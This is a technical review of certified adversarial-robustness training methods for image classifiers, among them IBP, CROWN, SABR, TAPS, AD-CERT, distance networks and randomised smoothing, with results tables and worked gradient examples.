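With ordinary gradients, IBP leads in every row, which confirms the paradox under a strong verifier. With PGPE, CROWN leads in every row. Switching to PGPE lowers IBP's results by 3.2 to 4.2 points, presumably because its loss was already continuous and the noisy, incomplete gradient estimate only makes training harder. CROWN improves in three of four settings even with the same kind of estimate. This reversal is the best evidence that a poor optimisation path, rather than the bound itself, was limiting the tight relaxation's performance.

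A weakness of this comparison is that the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs started from a special initialisation for IBP. These starting points may have favoured different bounds. In a separate test on MNIST, the adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of 94.02% before PGPE training began. Training it with PGPE and CROWN raised this to only 94.50%, even with 1,024 loss evaluations per update and 1,192 GPU-hours. The starting point may therefore account for much of the final result.

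PGPE can also train on bounds that are awkward to differentiate. On a network with only 1,100 weights at ε = 0.1, CROWN reached 68.47% with ordinary gradients and 85.00% with PGPE. IBP with ordinary gradients reached 82.46%. Adding one step of slope optimisation to CROWN raised the PGPE result to 85.15%. Balauca and colleagues describe the slope-optimised bound as non-differentiable, but Lee and colleagues trained on similar one-step slopes with ordinary gradients.

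RGS reached 82.66% with CROWN on the same tiny network, 2.3 points less than PGPE. This is the fairest comparison between the two estimators because PGPE's missing directions matter least when there are few weights. It suggests that the jumps do some harm. On the 6,800-weight CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, RGS reached 41.14% and PGPE 38.95%. Balauca and colleagues attribute RGS's lead there to PGPE's slower training on larger networks.

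### Larger networks and larger radii

RGS made it possible to train networks with up to 1.25 million weights on CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights gave these results:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CROWN, RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |

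CROWN with RGS was best on both measures, but smoothing accounted for only a small part of its lead over IBP. The paradox did not appear at this radius and network size, since CROWN with ordinary gradients was already almost eight points ahead of IBP. RGS added another 1.75 points.

On the 5,200-weight MNIST network at ε = 0.1, RGS raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% with CROWN but lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% with IBP. General regularisation from weight noise might help every loss, whereas this difference fits the view that tight relaxations have a specific optimisation problem that averaging reduces.

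At large radii, CROWN still fell short of IBP even with smoothing. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the five-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 25.25% with CROWN and RGS, compared with 29.12% with IBP. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained network instead, further training with CROWN and RGS raised certified accuracy slightly, to 29.25%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN with RGS reached 87.04% from the usual start and IBP reached 87.71%. Starting from the IBP-trained network improved on IBP's result by about one point.

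Part of the remaining gap may still be an optimisation problem, since starting from IBP's weights helped so much. Balauca and colleagues suggest another cause. Large perturbations make many more neurons unstable, which makes a network much harder to certify, and IBP's strong regularisation counteracts this. If they are right, IBP's looseness is useful at large radii because it pushes training towards networks that are easier to certify. They also leave open whether discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

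These explanations are very hard to test on larger networks because of the computation required. RGS only doubles the work of ordinary CROWN training, but CROWN already requires a lot of computation. Based on the reported time per epoch, training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network took about 350 GPU-hours with CROWN and RGS, compared with one for IBP and a little over three for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues estimate that PGPE would take about 20 times as long as RGS on this network.

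Training the seven-layer network that the best methods use with CROWN would have taken more computation than was available. That network has 17.2 million weights and reached 63.24% at ε = 2/255 with MTL-IBP, while the largest network trained with CROWN and RGS reached 59.34%. The tight relaxation does better when the number of weights is the same, but a larger network with a loose bound does better for the same computing time.

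## Combining attacks with bounds

MTL-IBP, which produced the 63.24% result on the larger network, trains on a weighted sum of an attack loss and an IBP loss. This sum can be smaller than the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Several other leading methods also mix attacks with interval bounds during training and rely on a separate verifier to prove robustness. Because the attacked point depends on the weights, the gradient computation must either treat it as constant or include its derivative.

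### Losses between the attack and the bound

IBP training makes networks easy to certify partly by switching neurons off. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) measured this on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. At individual inputs, 26.2% of neurons were active in the IBP-trained network and 36.5% in a PGD-trained one. But 65.5% of the PGD network's neurons were unstable over the perturbation box, compared with 1.18% of the IBP network's. The paper's method, SABR, gave 35.9% active and 3.67% unstable neurons. A loss between those of IBP and PGD can therefore keep most of the PGD network's activity while avoiding most of its instability.

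De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a loss expressive if increasing a single parameter α from 0 to 1 raises it continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss. For small α, the loss usually underestimates the worst case.

Combining attacks with bounds during training does not weaken the final certificate, because the verifier computes its own sound bounds from the finished weights. But the verifier has to be strong. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 with their method, TAPS. IBP certified 24.36% of the test images, while a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits unstable ReLUs into their two linear pieces, certified 61.56%. For an IBP-trained network of the same architecture, the two figures were 53.54% and 56.14%.

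### Weighted sums of two losses

Write m for the margins at the attacked input, p for the IBP lower bounds on the margins, and L_adv and L_IBP for the corresponding losses. De Palma and colleagues study three ways to combine them:

- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP
- CC-IBP: L(−[(1 − α)m + αp], y)
- Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

All three follow the same plan. In this drawing and the ones below, a double bar marks where the gradient stops if the program holds the attacked point constant:

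    x, ε → attack → attacked input ‖ → network → m ─┐

├→ loss
    x, ε → IBP through the whole network ───────→ p ─┘

The attack term is differentiated in the usual way at a single input, so a neuron that is off at that input passes no gradient back. The gradient of the IBP term flows through the upper and lower bounds of every interval, and through the absolute values of the weights used to compute them. An unstable neuron that is off at the attacked input can therefore still receive a gradient through its upper bound.

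The toy network from the first section shows how the three losses differ in size. At the worst input the margin is 0.5, and the IBP bound is −0.5. With α = 0.5, the losses and their derivatives with respect to the weight w = 2 are:

| Loss | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| CC-IBP | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| IBP only | 0.97 | 0.62 |

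The differences become much larger when the interval bound is very loose. Suppose there are two classes, the attacked margin is 3, the IBP bound is −20 and α = 0.01. The magnitude of the loss's derivative with respect to the IBP bound is then 0.01 for MTL-IBP, about 0.0006 for CC-IBP and about 0.00003 for Exp-IBP. MTL-IBP gives the IBP gradient a fixed weight. CC-IBP reduces this weight when the mixed margin is well above zero, and Exp-IBP reduces it when the IBP loss is much larger than the attack loss.

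This fits the values of α that worked best in practice. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and around 0.1 for Exp-IBP, so the same α has different effects in different methods. At ε = 8/255, the best value was about 0.5 for all three.

Once tuned, the three methods performed similarly. Their certified accuracies ranged from 61.65% to 63.78% at ε = 2/255, and from 35.04% to 35.44% at ε = 8/255. De Palma and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They still suggest that the exact formula matters less than having a weight to tune.

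Holding the attacked input constant is easiest to justify in MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. Both losses increase with L_adv, so an input that maximises L_adv also maximises the combined loss, and the envelope theorem applies under its usual conditions. But in CC-IBP with more than two classes, mixing in the IBP bounds changes how much each wrong class contributes, so the input that maximises L_adv may not maximise the CC-IBP loss.

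The best α does not necessarily bring the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues compared the two losses on held-out CIFAR-10 images for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. Computing the exact worst-case loss was infeasible, so they used a tight upper bound from 15 seconds of branch and bound for each margin. At ε = 2/255, the models with the lowest sum of ordinary and branch-and-bound losses were trained with losses that overestimated this bound. At ε = 8/255, the best models by the same measure were trained with losses that underestimated it. The first result is more conclusive, because a loss above the upper bound must also exceed the true worst-case loss, while a loss below the bound could still be accurate.

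### SABR's small box

SABR runs IBP on a small box near the attacked input instead of on the whole perturbation region. It first chooses a fraction λ and sets the small radius to τ = λε. PGD finds an attacked input, and the program moves it just far enough towards the original input for a box of radius τ to fit inside the allowed region. The result is the centre c:

    x, ε → PGD → attacked input → move inwards → c ‖ → IBP on [c − τ, c + τ] → loss

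The loss is the cross-entropy of the IBP margin bounds over this small box. It equals the attack loss at λ = 0 and the full IBP loss at λ = 1. In the toy network with λ = 0.2, the attacked input (1, 0) moves to c = (0.9, 0.1), and the box has radius 0.1. The first neuron's interval shrinks from [−1, 2] to [1.4, 2], so the neuron becomes stable. The margin bound is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55.

The gradient reaches every layer through the interval limits, as in ordinary IBP, but the part that comes from the interval widths is smaller. The second section showed that IBP acts like an L1 penalty near a weight of zero, with a strength proportional to the width of the interval entering through that weight. In the first layer, SABR multiplies this width by λ. Müller and colleagues also prove that the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it if negative interval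 centres are more common than positive ones of the same size, an imbalance they observed in trained networks. Shrinking the input box can therefore weaken the penalty much more in later layers than in the first.

Müller and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with SABR at λ = 0.05 and another with IBP. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient of its training loss and that of the ordinary loss, which was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. The similarity to the gradient of the loss on attacked images was 0.91 for SABR and 0.80 for IBP. These figures suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict less under SABR, but each training loss was measured on a different network, so part of the difference may come from the weights.

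As the second section noted, the envelope theorem does not justify holding c constant, because PGD does not choose c to maximise the loss over the small box. A one-dimensional example shows the missing term. Suppose the attack tries to maximise

g(x) = wx − x²/2

for x between −1 and 1, with w = 0.5. The maximum is at x = w. The largest value is w²/2, whose derivative with respect to w is 0.5. Holding x constant gives the same derivative, so the shortcut is exact for the attack loss.

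Now place a box of radius τ = 0.1 around c = w. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, which gives

w(c + τ) − (c − τ)²/2

With c held constant, the derivative is c + τ = 0.6. But c also changes with w, and the bound changes by w − (c − τ) = 0.1 per unit change in c. The full derivative is therefore 0.7. The missing part equals τ in this example, so it disappears as the box shrinks to a point.

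Real attacks often behave differently from this smooth one. If PGD ends at a corner of the allowed region, c lies at a corner of a slightly smaller region. Small weight changes do not move it, so holding c constant adds no error to the gradient. If PGD ends elsewhere, its signed steps usually return the same point under tiny weight changes, then a different one once the weights have changed enough. Automatic differentiation would give a zero derivative for c whether or not the program detached it. The missing 0.1 would then appear as jumps in the loss between training steps, as in the sawtooth experiment of the previous section.

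### COLT's frozen layers

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, moves the attack inside the network. It computes a DeepZ relaxation through the first layers and then searches the resulting region of hidden values for a point that raises the loss. Training proceeds in stages:

    stage 1:      x, ε → attack on the input ‖ → layers 1 to L → loss
    stage k + 1:  x, ε → relaxation through layers 1 to k ‖ → attack → layers k + 1 to L → loss

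Training updates every layer in the first stage, but in stage k + 1 it freezes the weights of layers 1 to k. Later losses cannot change these weights, even if different ones would give the attack a much smaller region to search. The remaining layers have to become robust to the region that the frozen layers produce.

Freezing the early layers avoids differentiating the attacked hidden point with respect to the region's limits, but it also removes the gradient that would train those layers to produce tight bounds. Mao and colleagues cite their improvement over COLT as evidence for training all layers jointly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, COLT's published certified accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 35.10% for TAPS. But TAPS also uses a different relaxation and training procedure, and plain IBP, which uses no attack, reaches 34.97%.

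Fan and Li (2021) offer a closer comparison, having trained on an equally weighted sum of attack and IBP losses within a COLT-like sequence of stages. At the same radius, IBP certified 26.22% of images. With joint training and the same loss weights, MTL-IBP reached 34.61%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the staged procedure and partly to their specialised initialisation and regularisation. The comparison is therefore consistent with freezing being harmful, but it does not isolate the effect of freezing.

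### TAPS and the attack inside the box

TAPS also attacks hidden values, but it trains the whole network at once. It splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, each made of consecutive layers. IBP carries the input box through the feature extractor and gives limits l and u for its outputs. PGD then searches the box [l, u] for a point v on which the classifier does badly:

    forward:   x, ε → IBP through extractor → [l, u] → attack → v → classifier → loss
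    backward:  loss → classifier → v → gradient connector → l and u → extractor

IBP makes the hidden box too large, and PGD may miss the worst point inside it, so their errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. On a small MNIST network, where an exact solver could compute the true worst-case loss, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. But the study of α by De Palma and colleagues suggests that greater precision alone does not necessarily produce a better network.

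The attack runs separately for each wrong class i. The TAPS loss is

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(max over v in [l, u] of F_i(v) − F_y(v)))

where F_i and F_y are the classifier's logits for class i and the true class y, and the sum runs over all wrong classes. A single search for the largest cross-entropy could settle on a point that the classifier still gets right, even though another point in the box is misclassified. Separate searches look for the worst case of each margin.

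On MNIST, using separate searches instead of a single search made training much more stable when the classifier had one ReLU layer. Training with a single search collapsed to 31.47% ordinary accuracy, while separate searches gave 97.94% ordinary and 93.62% certified accuracy. With three or six ReLU layers, a single search also worked, and its certified accuracy was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower than with separate searches.

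If the classifier contains no ReLU, TAPS with exact searches reduces to IBP. In the toy network, IBP gives h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 2. The margin h₂ − h₁ + 0.5 is linear in these values, so an attack in the hidden box minimises the margin at h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 and returns −0.5, which is also the IBP bound.

### The gradient connector

The backward step from v to l and u needs a rule. Mao and colleagues call it the gradient connector. They treat every coordinate separately, assuming that the limits of one coordinate do not affect the attacked value of another. This holds exactly for an attack with one signed step, apart from its starting point, and is an approximation for longer attacks. For a single coordinate, the rule is

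∂v/∂l = max(0, 1 − (v − l)/(c(u − l)))

∂v/∂u = max(0, 1 − (u − v)/(c(u − l)))

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the centre of SABR's box. At c = 1, the connector is linear and divides the gradient between the two limits according to where v lies between them. As c approaches 0, the connector becomes binary and passes the gradient to a limit only when v equals that limit. Mao and colleagues use c = 0.5. When l and u coincide, they set both derivatives to 0.5, so that the two limits together pass on the whole gradient.

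Suppose the box is [0, 4], the attack stops at v = 3, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit that v increases. The connectors give:

| Connector | ∂v/∂l | ∂v/∂u | Gradient for l | Gradient for u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectified, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the loss keeps rising at the same rate up to v = 4, a perfect attack would stop there, and the correct gradients would be 0 for l and 2 for u. The binary connector passes on none of this gradient because the attack stopped short of the limit. The rectified connector passes on half of it. The linear connector passes on more, but also gives l a positive gradient. A descent step would then lower l and widen the box on the side away from the attack. This cannot happen in IBP, because the gradient for a lower limit is never positive.

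The choice of connector matters only when the attack is imperfect or the loss has kinks. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds its unique maximum, all connectors give the same gradient. In each coordinate, the maximum is either strictly inside the interval, where the loss has zero slope and every connector passes on zero, or at a limit, where every connector passes the whole gradient to that limit and nothing to the other. The linear connector can also be interpreted through the envelope theorem. If we write v = l + s(u − l), where the relative position s always lies between 0 and 1, then holding s constant gives exactly the derivatives of the linear connector.

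A substitute gradient can also point the wrong way. If the loss in the example peaked at v = 2.5 and the attack overshot to 3, the slope there would be negative. The correct gradient for u would be zero, but the rectified connector would give u a negative gradient, and a descent step would widen the box. The rule with c = 0.5 therefore produces some errors of this kind but keeps a signal that the binary rule would lose.

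Mao and colleagues varied c from 0 to 1 and measured TAPS accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier is correct at every attacked hidden point. TAPS accuracy peaked at c = 0.5, and the binary connector did poorly on both TAPS accuracy and ordinary accuracy. TAPS accuracy is a reasonable proxy for certified accuracy, which they did not report in this ablation, since the correlation between the two across their models was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. Still, the ablation supports only the limited conclusion that the network fits the TAPS loss better with the rectified connector than with the binary one.

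### Scaling the TAPS gradient

TAPS does not rely on the connector alone to train the feature extractor. Its full objective is the product L_TAPS · L_IBP, with each loss averaged over the batch before the multiplication. The IBP factor supplies an exact gradient path to every layer, even when the connector passes nothing. Mao and colleagues then change the balance between the two factors by replacing the product's gradient with

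α · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + (1 − α) · L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP

At α = 0.5, this is half the true gradient of the product. At other values, it is not a multiple of that gradient, but it has the same direction as the gradient of L_TAPS^α · L_IBP^(1−α), as differentiating the logarithm of that expression shows. The scaled update therefore resembles Exp-IBP, with the TAPS loss in place of the ordinary attack loss.

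Mao and colleagues report the balance as a weight w = α/(1 − α), so w = 5 means α = 5/6. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 they found:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 97.60% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| w = 1 | 97.86% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| w = 5 | 98.16% | 93.55% | 6.9 s |
| w = 10 | 98.25% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| w = 15 | 98.53% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
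| w = 20 | 98.75% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| Scaled TAPS gradient only | 98.00% | 45.00% | 569.7 s |
| TAPS loss only | 98.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

The last four rows cover only the test images that the verifier could process within two days. Strong attacks still failed on at least 94% of images in the last two rows. These networks may therefore be almost as robust as the others but much harder to certify. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy hardly differed between w = 5 (20.82%) and w = 10 (20.89%), so no single weight is clearly best.

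The position of the split also changes the balance between the attack and the bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, moving from no ReLU layers in the classifier to five raised certified accuracy from 56.14% to 61.56%. At ε = 8/255, one ReLU layer gave 35.10%, two gave 33.12%, and six gave 34.44%. At this larger radius, Mao and colleagues found that the network trained with one ReLU layer had the highest TAPS accuracy under every split they tested, including the splits used to train the other networks. This is a sign that optimisation was failing, because the other networks minimised their own losses less well than a network trained on a different loss.

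STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It first runs an ordinary attack, places a small box around the result, and carries only this box through the feature extractor before attacking the hidden values:

    x, ε → PGD → c ‖ → IBP on [c − τ, c + τ] → [l, u] → attack → v → classifier → loss

In STAPS, the connector passes the gradient from v back to the limits, as in TAPS, but the gradient stops at c, so the term missing from SABR's gradient is missing here too. Compared with TAPS, STAPS raised certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 20.82% to 22.16%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lowered certified accuracy from 35.10% to 34.65% but raised standard accuracy by three percentage points.

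### How strong the attack has to be

Combined methods often use single-step attacks successfully, even though Madry and colleagues found that training on a single signed step left a network with no accuracy under PGD (see the second section). De Palma and colleagues used eight steps for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. In every other setting they used one step from a random start, large enough to push the attacked input to the boundary. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, whose method is AD-CERT, uses one step in three of its five settings: MNIST at ε = 0.3, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and TinyImageNet.

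Certification rules out the failure that Madry and colleagues saw, because no attack can succeed on a certified image. The AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 withstood AutoAttack, a strong, standard set of attacks, on 36.69% of test images, and the verifier certified 35.84%. AutoAttack could therefore have missed a successful attack on at most 0.85% of the test images. On TinyImageNet, the gap between the two rates was 2.95 percentage points.

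The IBP term is a plausible explanation. If a network is linear over the perturbation box and has two classes, one sufficiently large signed gradient step reaches the worst corner exactly. IBP training leaves few unstable neurons, so the network is close to linear over the box, and one step may find a nearly worst input. One step is much less reliable in a PGD-trained network, where most neurons can be unstable. This reasoning suggests that a single step is riskier when α is small. Both papers used eight steps for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they gave the IBP term little weight. A direct test would vary the number of steps and α together.

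Single-step attacks also save much computation. If an ordinary training step takes time T, MTL-IBP and SABR take (M + 2)T with an M-step attack, according to the distillation paper. This is 3T with one attack step and 10T with eight. TAPS multiplies the attack computation by the number of classes, although each attack runs only through the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with five ReLU layers in the classifier, TAPS took about 39 hours to train on one graphics processor.

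The envelope theorem applies better to MTL-IBP with more attack steps, because the attacked input gets closer to a true maximum. For SABR, more steps do not restore the missing term, since even a perfect attack maximises the wrong function. In TAPS, a better search reduces the differences between connectors.

### Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher

AD-CERT replaces the attack loss with a signal from a second network. This teacher has the same architecture and has already undergone adversarial training. The network in training, called the student, tries to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities:

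    x → teacher → P_t ‖ ───────────────────────────┐
    x, ε → attack on student → x_adv ‖ → student → P_s ─┼→ loss
    x, ε → IBP through student ──────────────→ L_IBP ─┘

The loss is

(1 − α) · KL(P_t ‖ P_s) + α · L_IBP

P_t is the teacher's set of probabilities on the clean image, and P_s is the student's on the attacked image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The double bar in the formula is standard notation and does not mark a gradient stop.

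The training program detaches the teacher, which removes nothing from the gradient. The teacher's weights are fixed and its input is the clean image, so P_t does not depend on the student. If the teacher also saw the attacked image, P_t would depend on the student through the attack, and detaching the teacher could remove part of the gradient. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, giving the teacher the attacked image lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.03%. This change also altered the student's targets, so the lower accuracy cannot be attributed to the gradient.

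The attacked input needs a separate justification. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy against the true label does not generally maximise the KL term, so the envelope theorem does not apply, for a reason similar to the one in SABR.

For the logit of class i, the gradient of the KL term is P_s(i) − P_t(i). Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula with a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.95, the ordinary gradient is −0.05, so training raises the true class's logit further, while the distillation gradient is +0.05, so training lowers it. With two classes, the KL term is smallest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A finite target might reduce the conflict with IBP, because enlarging the weights is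 one way to increase the margin, and it also widens the intervals.

AD-CERT is not an expressive loss as De Palma and colleagues define it, because the KL term can be larger or smaller than the attack loss. It still gave the highest published certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all five settings tested. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it beat the best earlier method by between 0.31 and 0.48 points. Over three random seeds at ε = 8/255, it averaged 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 35.05% and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. With so few runs, the smaller leads are uncertain.

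The closest competitor to AD-CERT is CC-DIST, from De Palma's 2026 paper on learning from robust teachers. CC-DIST trains the student to match the teacher's hidden features instead of its probabilities. It matches them to a mixture of the student's features at the attacked input and their IBP bounds, so part of the teacher's signal reaches the student through the intervals. In AD-CERT, that signal passes only through the attacked input, and the intervals are used only for the IBP loss.

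*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT and CC-DIST using the same teacher and settings. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 points higher, but its ordinary accuracy was lower. The settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, however, and CC-DIST's certified accuracy was 59.80% with them, compared with 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments. Most of the 5.40 points may therefore reflect the choice of teacher and settings. The comparison is only weak evidence that keeping the teacher's signal out of the intervals is better.

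## Substitute gradients in distance networks, randomised smoothing and compressed networks

The connector in TAPS supplies a missing derivative at one point in an otherwise ordinary network, but in other certifiable designs the problem affects the whole network. Neurons in a distance network pass back almost no gradient, randomised smoothing has a gradient that training can only estimate from samples, and rounding the weights to fewer bits has a derivative of zero. Training then needs to use a substitute gradient or replace the original function with a smoother one.

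### One coordinate at a time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. (Their first author is not the Zhang of the CROWN-IBP paper.) The neuron outputs the largest difference between a coordinate of its input and the matching weight:

u(x) = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b

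If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε. This holds for every layer, so it holds for each logit of the whole network. A margin above 2ε therefore certifies the prediction, and computing the margin takes only one ordinary forward pass.

These networks are hard to train because their gradients are sparse. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which differ from their weights by 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5. With b = 0, the output is 1.0, and only the first coordinate receives a gradient, although the second difference is almost as large. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained with these exact gradients, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed during an epoch.

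Their remedy replaces the maximum with an ℓp norm. With z = x − w,

‖z‖_p = (Σ |z_i|^p)^(1/p)

∂‖z‖_p/∂z_i = sign(z_i) · (|z_i|/‖z‖_p)^(p−1)

For the three differences above, this gives:

| p | Output | Derivative 1 | Derivative 2 | Derivative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.435 | 0.697 | 0.627 | −0.348 |
| 8 | 1.046 | 0.729 | 0.349 | −0.006 |
| 32 | 1.001 | 0.968 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| ∞ | 1.000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

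A small p spreads the gradient over several coordinates, while a large p stays close to the true ℓ∞ distance. Training starts at p = 8, raises p exponentially to 1,000, and ends with some epochs at p = ∞, so that the finished network has the exact neurons that the certificate requires. The program also uses the ℓp norm in the forward pass, so it computes the exact gradient of an approximate network.

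Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested this change on its own, using CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Certified accuracy rose from 7.02% to 32.56%, one of the largest effects of any gradient choice in certified training. When they put a small conventional network on top of the distance layers and trained it with IBP, accuracy rose only from 27.76% to 29.71%. In that setup, initialising each distance layer to copy its input added another five points.

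### The cost of a small p

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that the ℓp norm undermines the loss used with it. In the table above, the absolute derivatives add up to 1 at p = ∞ but to 1.08 at p = 8, so a change of ε in every input can move the output by more than ε. A layer with d inputs can amplify the change by up to d^(1/p). In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, this limit is 2.73 for the first layer and 2.91 for each of the others, which multiply to about 568 for the whole network.

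To test whether amplification this large occurs, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took a trained network, set p back to 8 and ran PGD around the test images. They found an average amplification of at least 123.5. The test used the final weights, which may behave differently from those early in training, when p is 8.

The original method trained with a hinge loss, max(θ − margin, 0), which is zero once the margin reaches θ. Certification at 8/255 needs a margin of only 16/255, but a threshold near that value worked badly because at p = 8 a network can reach such a margin without being robust. The method therefore used θ = 80/255. By the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had reached this threshold. For the rest, the loss had a slope of −1 in the margin, so training raised the average margin regardless of which images were close to being certified.

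Zhang, Jiang and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with

λ · L(s · logits, y) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1)

L is the cross-entropy and s is a learned scale. The cross-entropy keeps enlarging margins while p is small, and λ falls towards zero as p rises. The second term, a clipped hinge loss, then concentrates on images that the network classifies correctly but with too small a margin. Its gradient is zero for misclassified images. Without the cross-entropy, accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing.

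| Loss | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, constant λ | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 40.06% |

The last run took 1,300 epochs, and p doubled about every 165 epochs while it was increasing. A run of 800 epochs still reached 39.61%, so longer training explains little of the gain.

The changing p also affects the optimiser. Adam adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, to the divisor of each update. At large p, many gradients are smaller than this constant. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, the default would shrink the update to about 9% of its intended size, while the 10⁻¹⁰ that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use leaves about 91%. They also reduce the weight Adam gives to past gradients, because those gradients were computed with a different p.

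Distance networks remain competitive at larger radii. The 40.06% from 2021 is still above the 35.84% reached in 2026 by AD-CERT, the best ReLU method in the previous section. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT does better, with about 65% against 54.12% for the distance network. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer distance network can certify every training image on datasets such as CIFAR-10 by storing the images as weights and comparing each input with them. The low accuracy on training images is therefore a failure of optimisation, although the proof doesn't cover new images.

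### Sampling the gradient of a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing certifies an input against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + δ) = c),  with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here the noise is part of the classifier, whereas the Gaussian loss smoothing described earlier adds noise to the weights during training only. If the most likely class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation shorter than

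R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. A program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* also notes the extra work that this requires whenever the classifier is used.

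Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, train on attacks against the smoothed classifier, a method they call SmoothAdv. The class that f returns is a step function of the input, so they use F(x), the probability that the network gives the true class. Its average over the noise is G(x), and the attack maximises −log G. Replacing the average with m noise samples and differentiating with respect to the input gives

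−∇ log((1/m) Σ F(x + δ_i)) = −Σ ∇F(x + δ_i) / Σ F(x + δ_i)

SmoothAdv averages F over the m noise samples before taking the logarithm. Averaging the m separate losses instead would give the gradient −(1/m) Σ ∇F(x + δ_i)/F(x + δ_i), which is identical for a single sample but can weight several samples very differently. If F is 0.9 at one noise sample and 0.1 at another, SmoothAdv gives both gradients a weight of 1, while the average of separate losses gives them weights of 0.56 and 5. An attack that averages separate losses therefore concentrates on noise samples that the network already misclassifies, and Salman and colleagues report that earlier work had found it ineffective.

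The SmoothAdv gradient is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average, G. Suppose F is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The true loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, but its estimate averages 1.20 with one sample, 0.80 with four and 0.74 with eight. For a large number of samples m, the bias is roughly Var(F)/(2mG²), so it falls as 1/m, faster than the random error, which falls as 1/√m.

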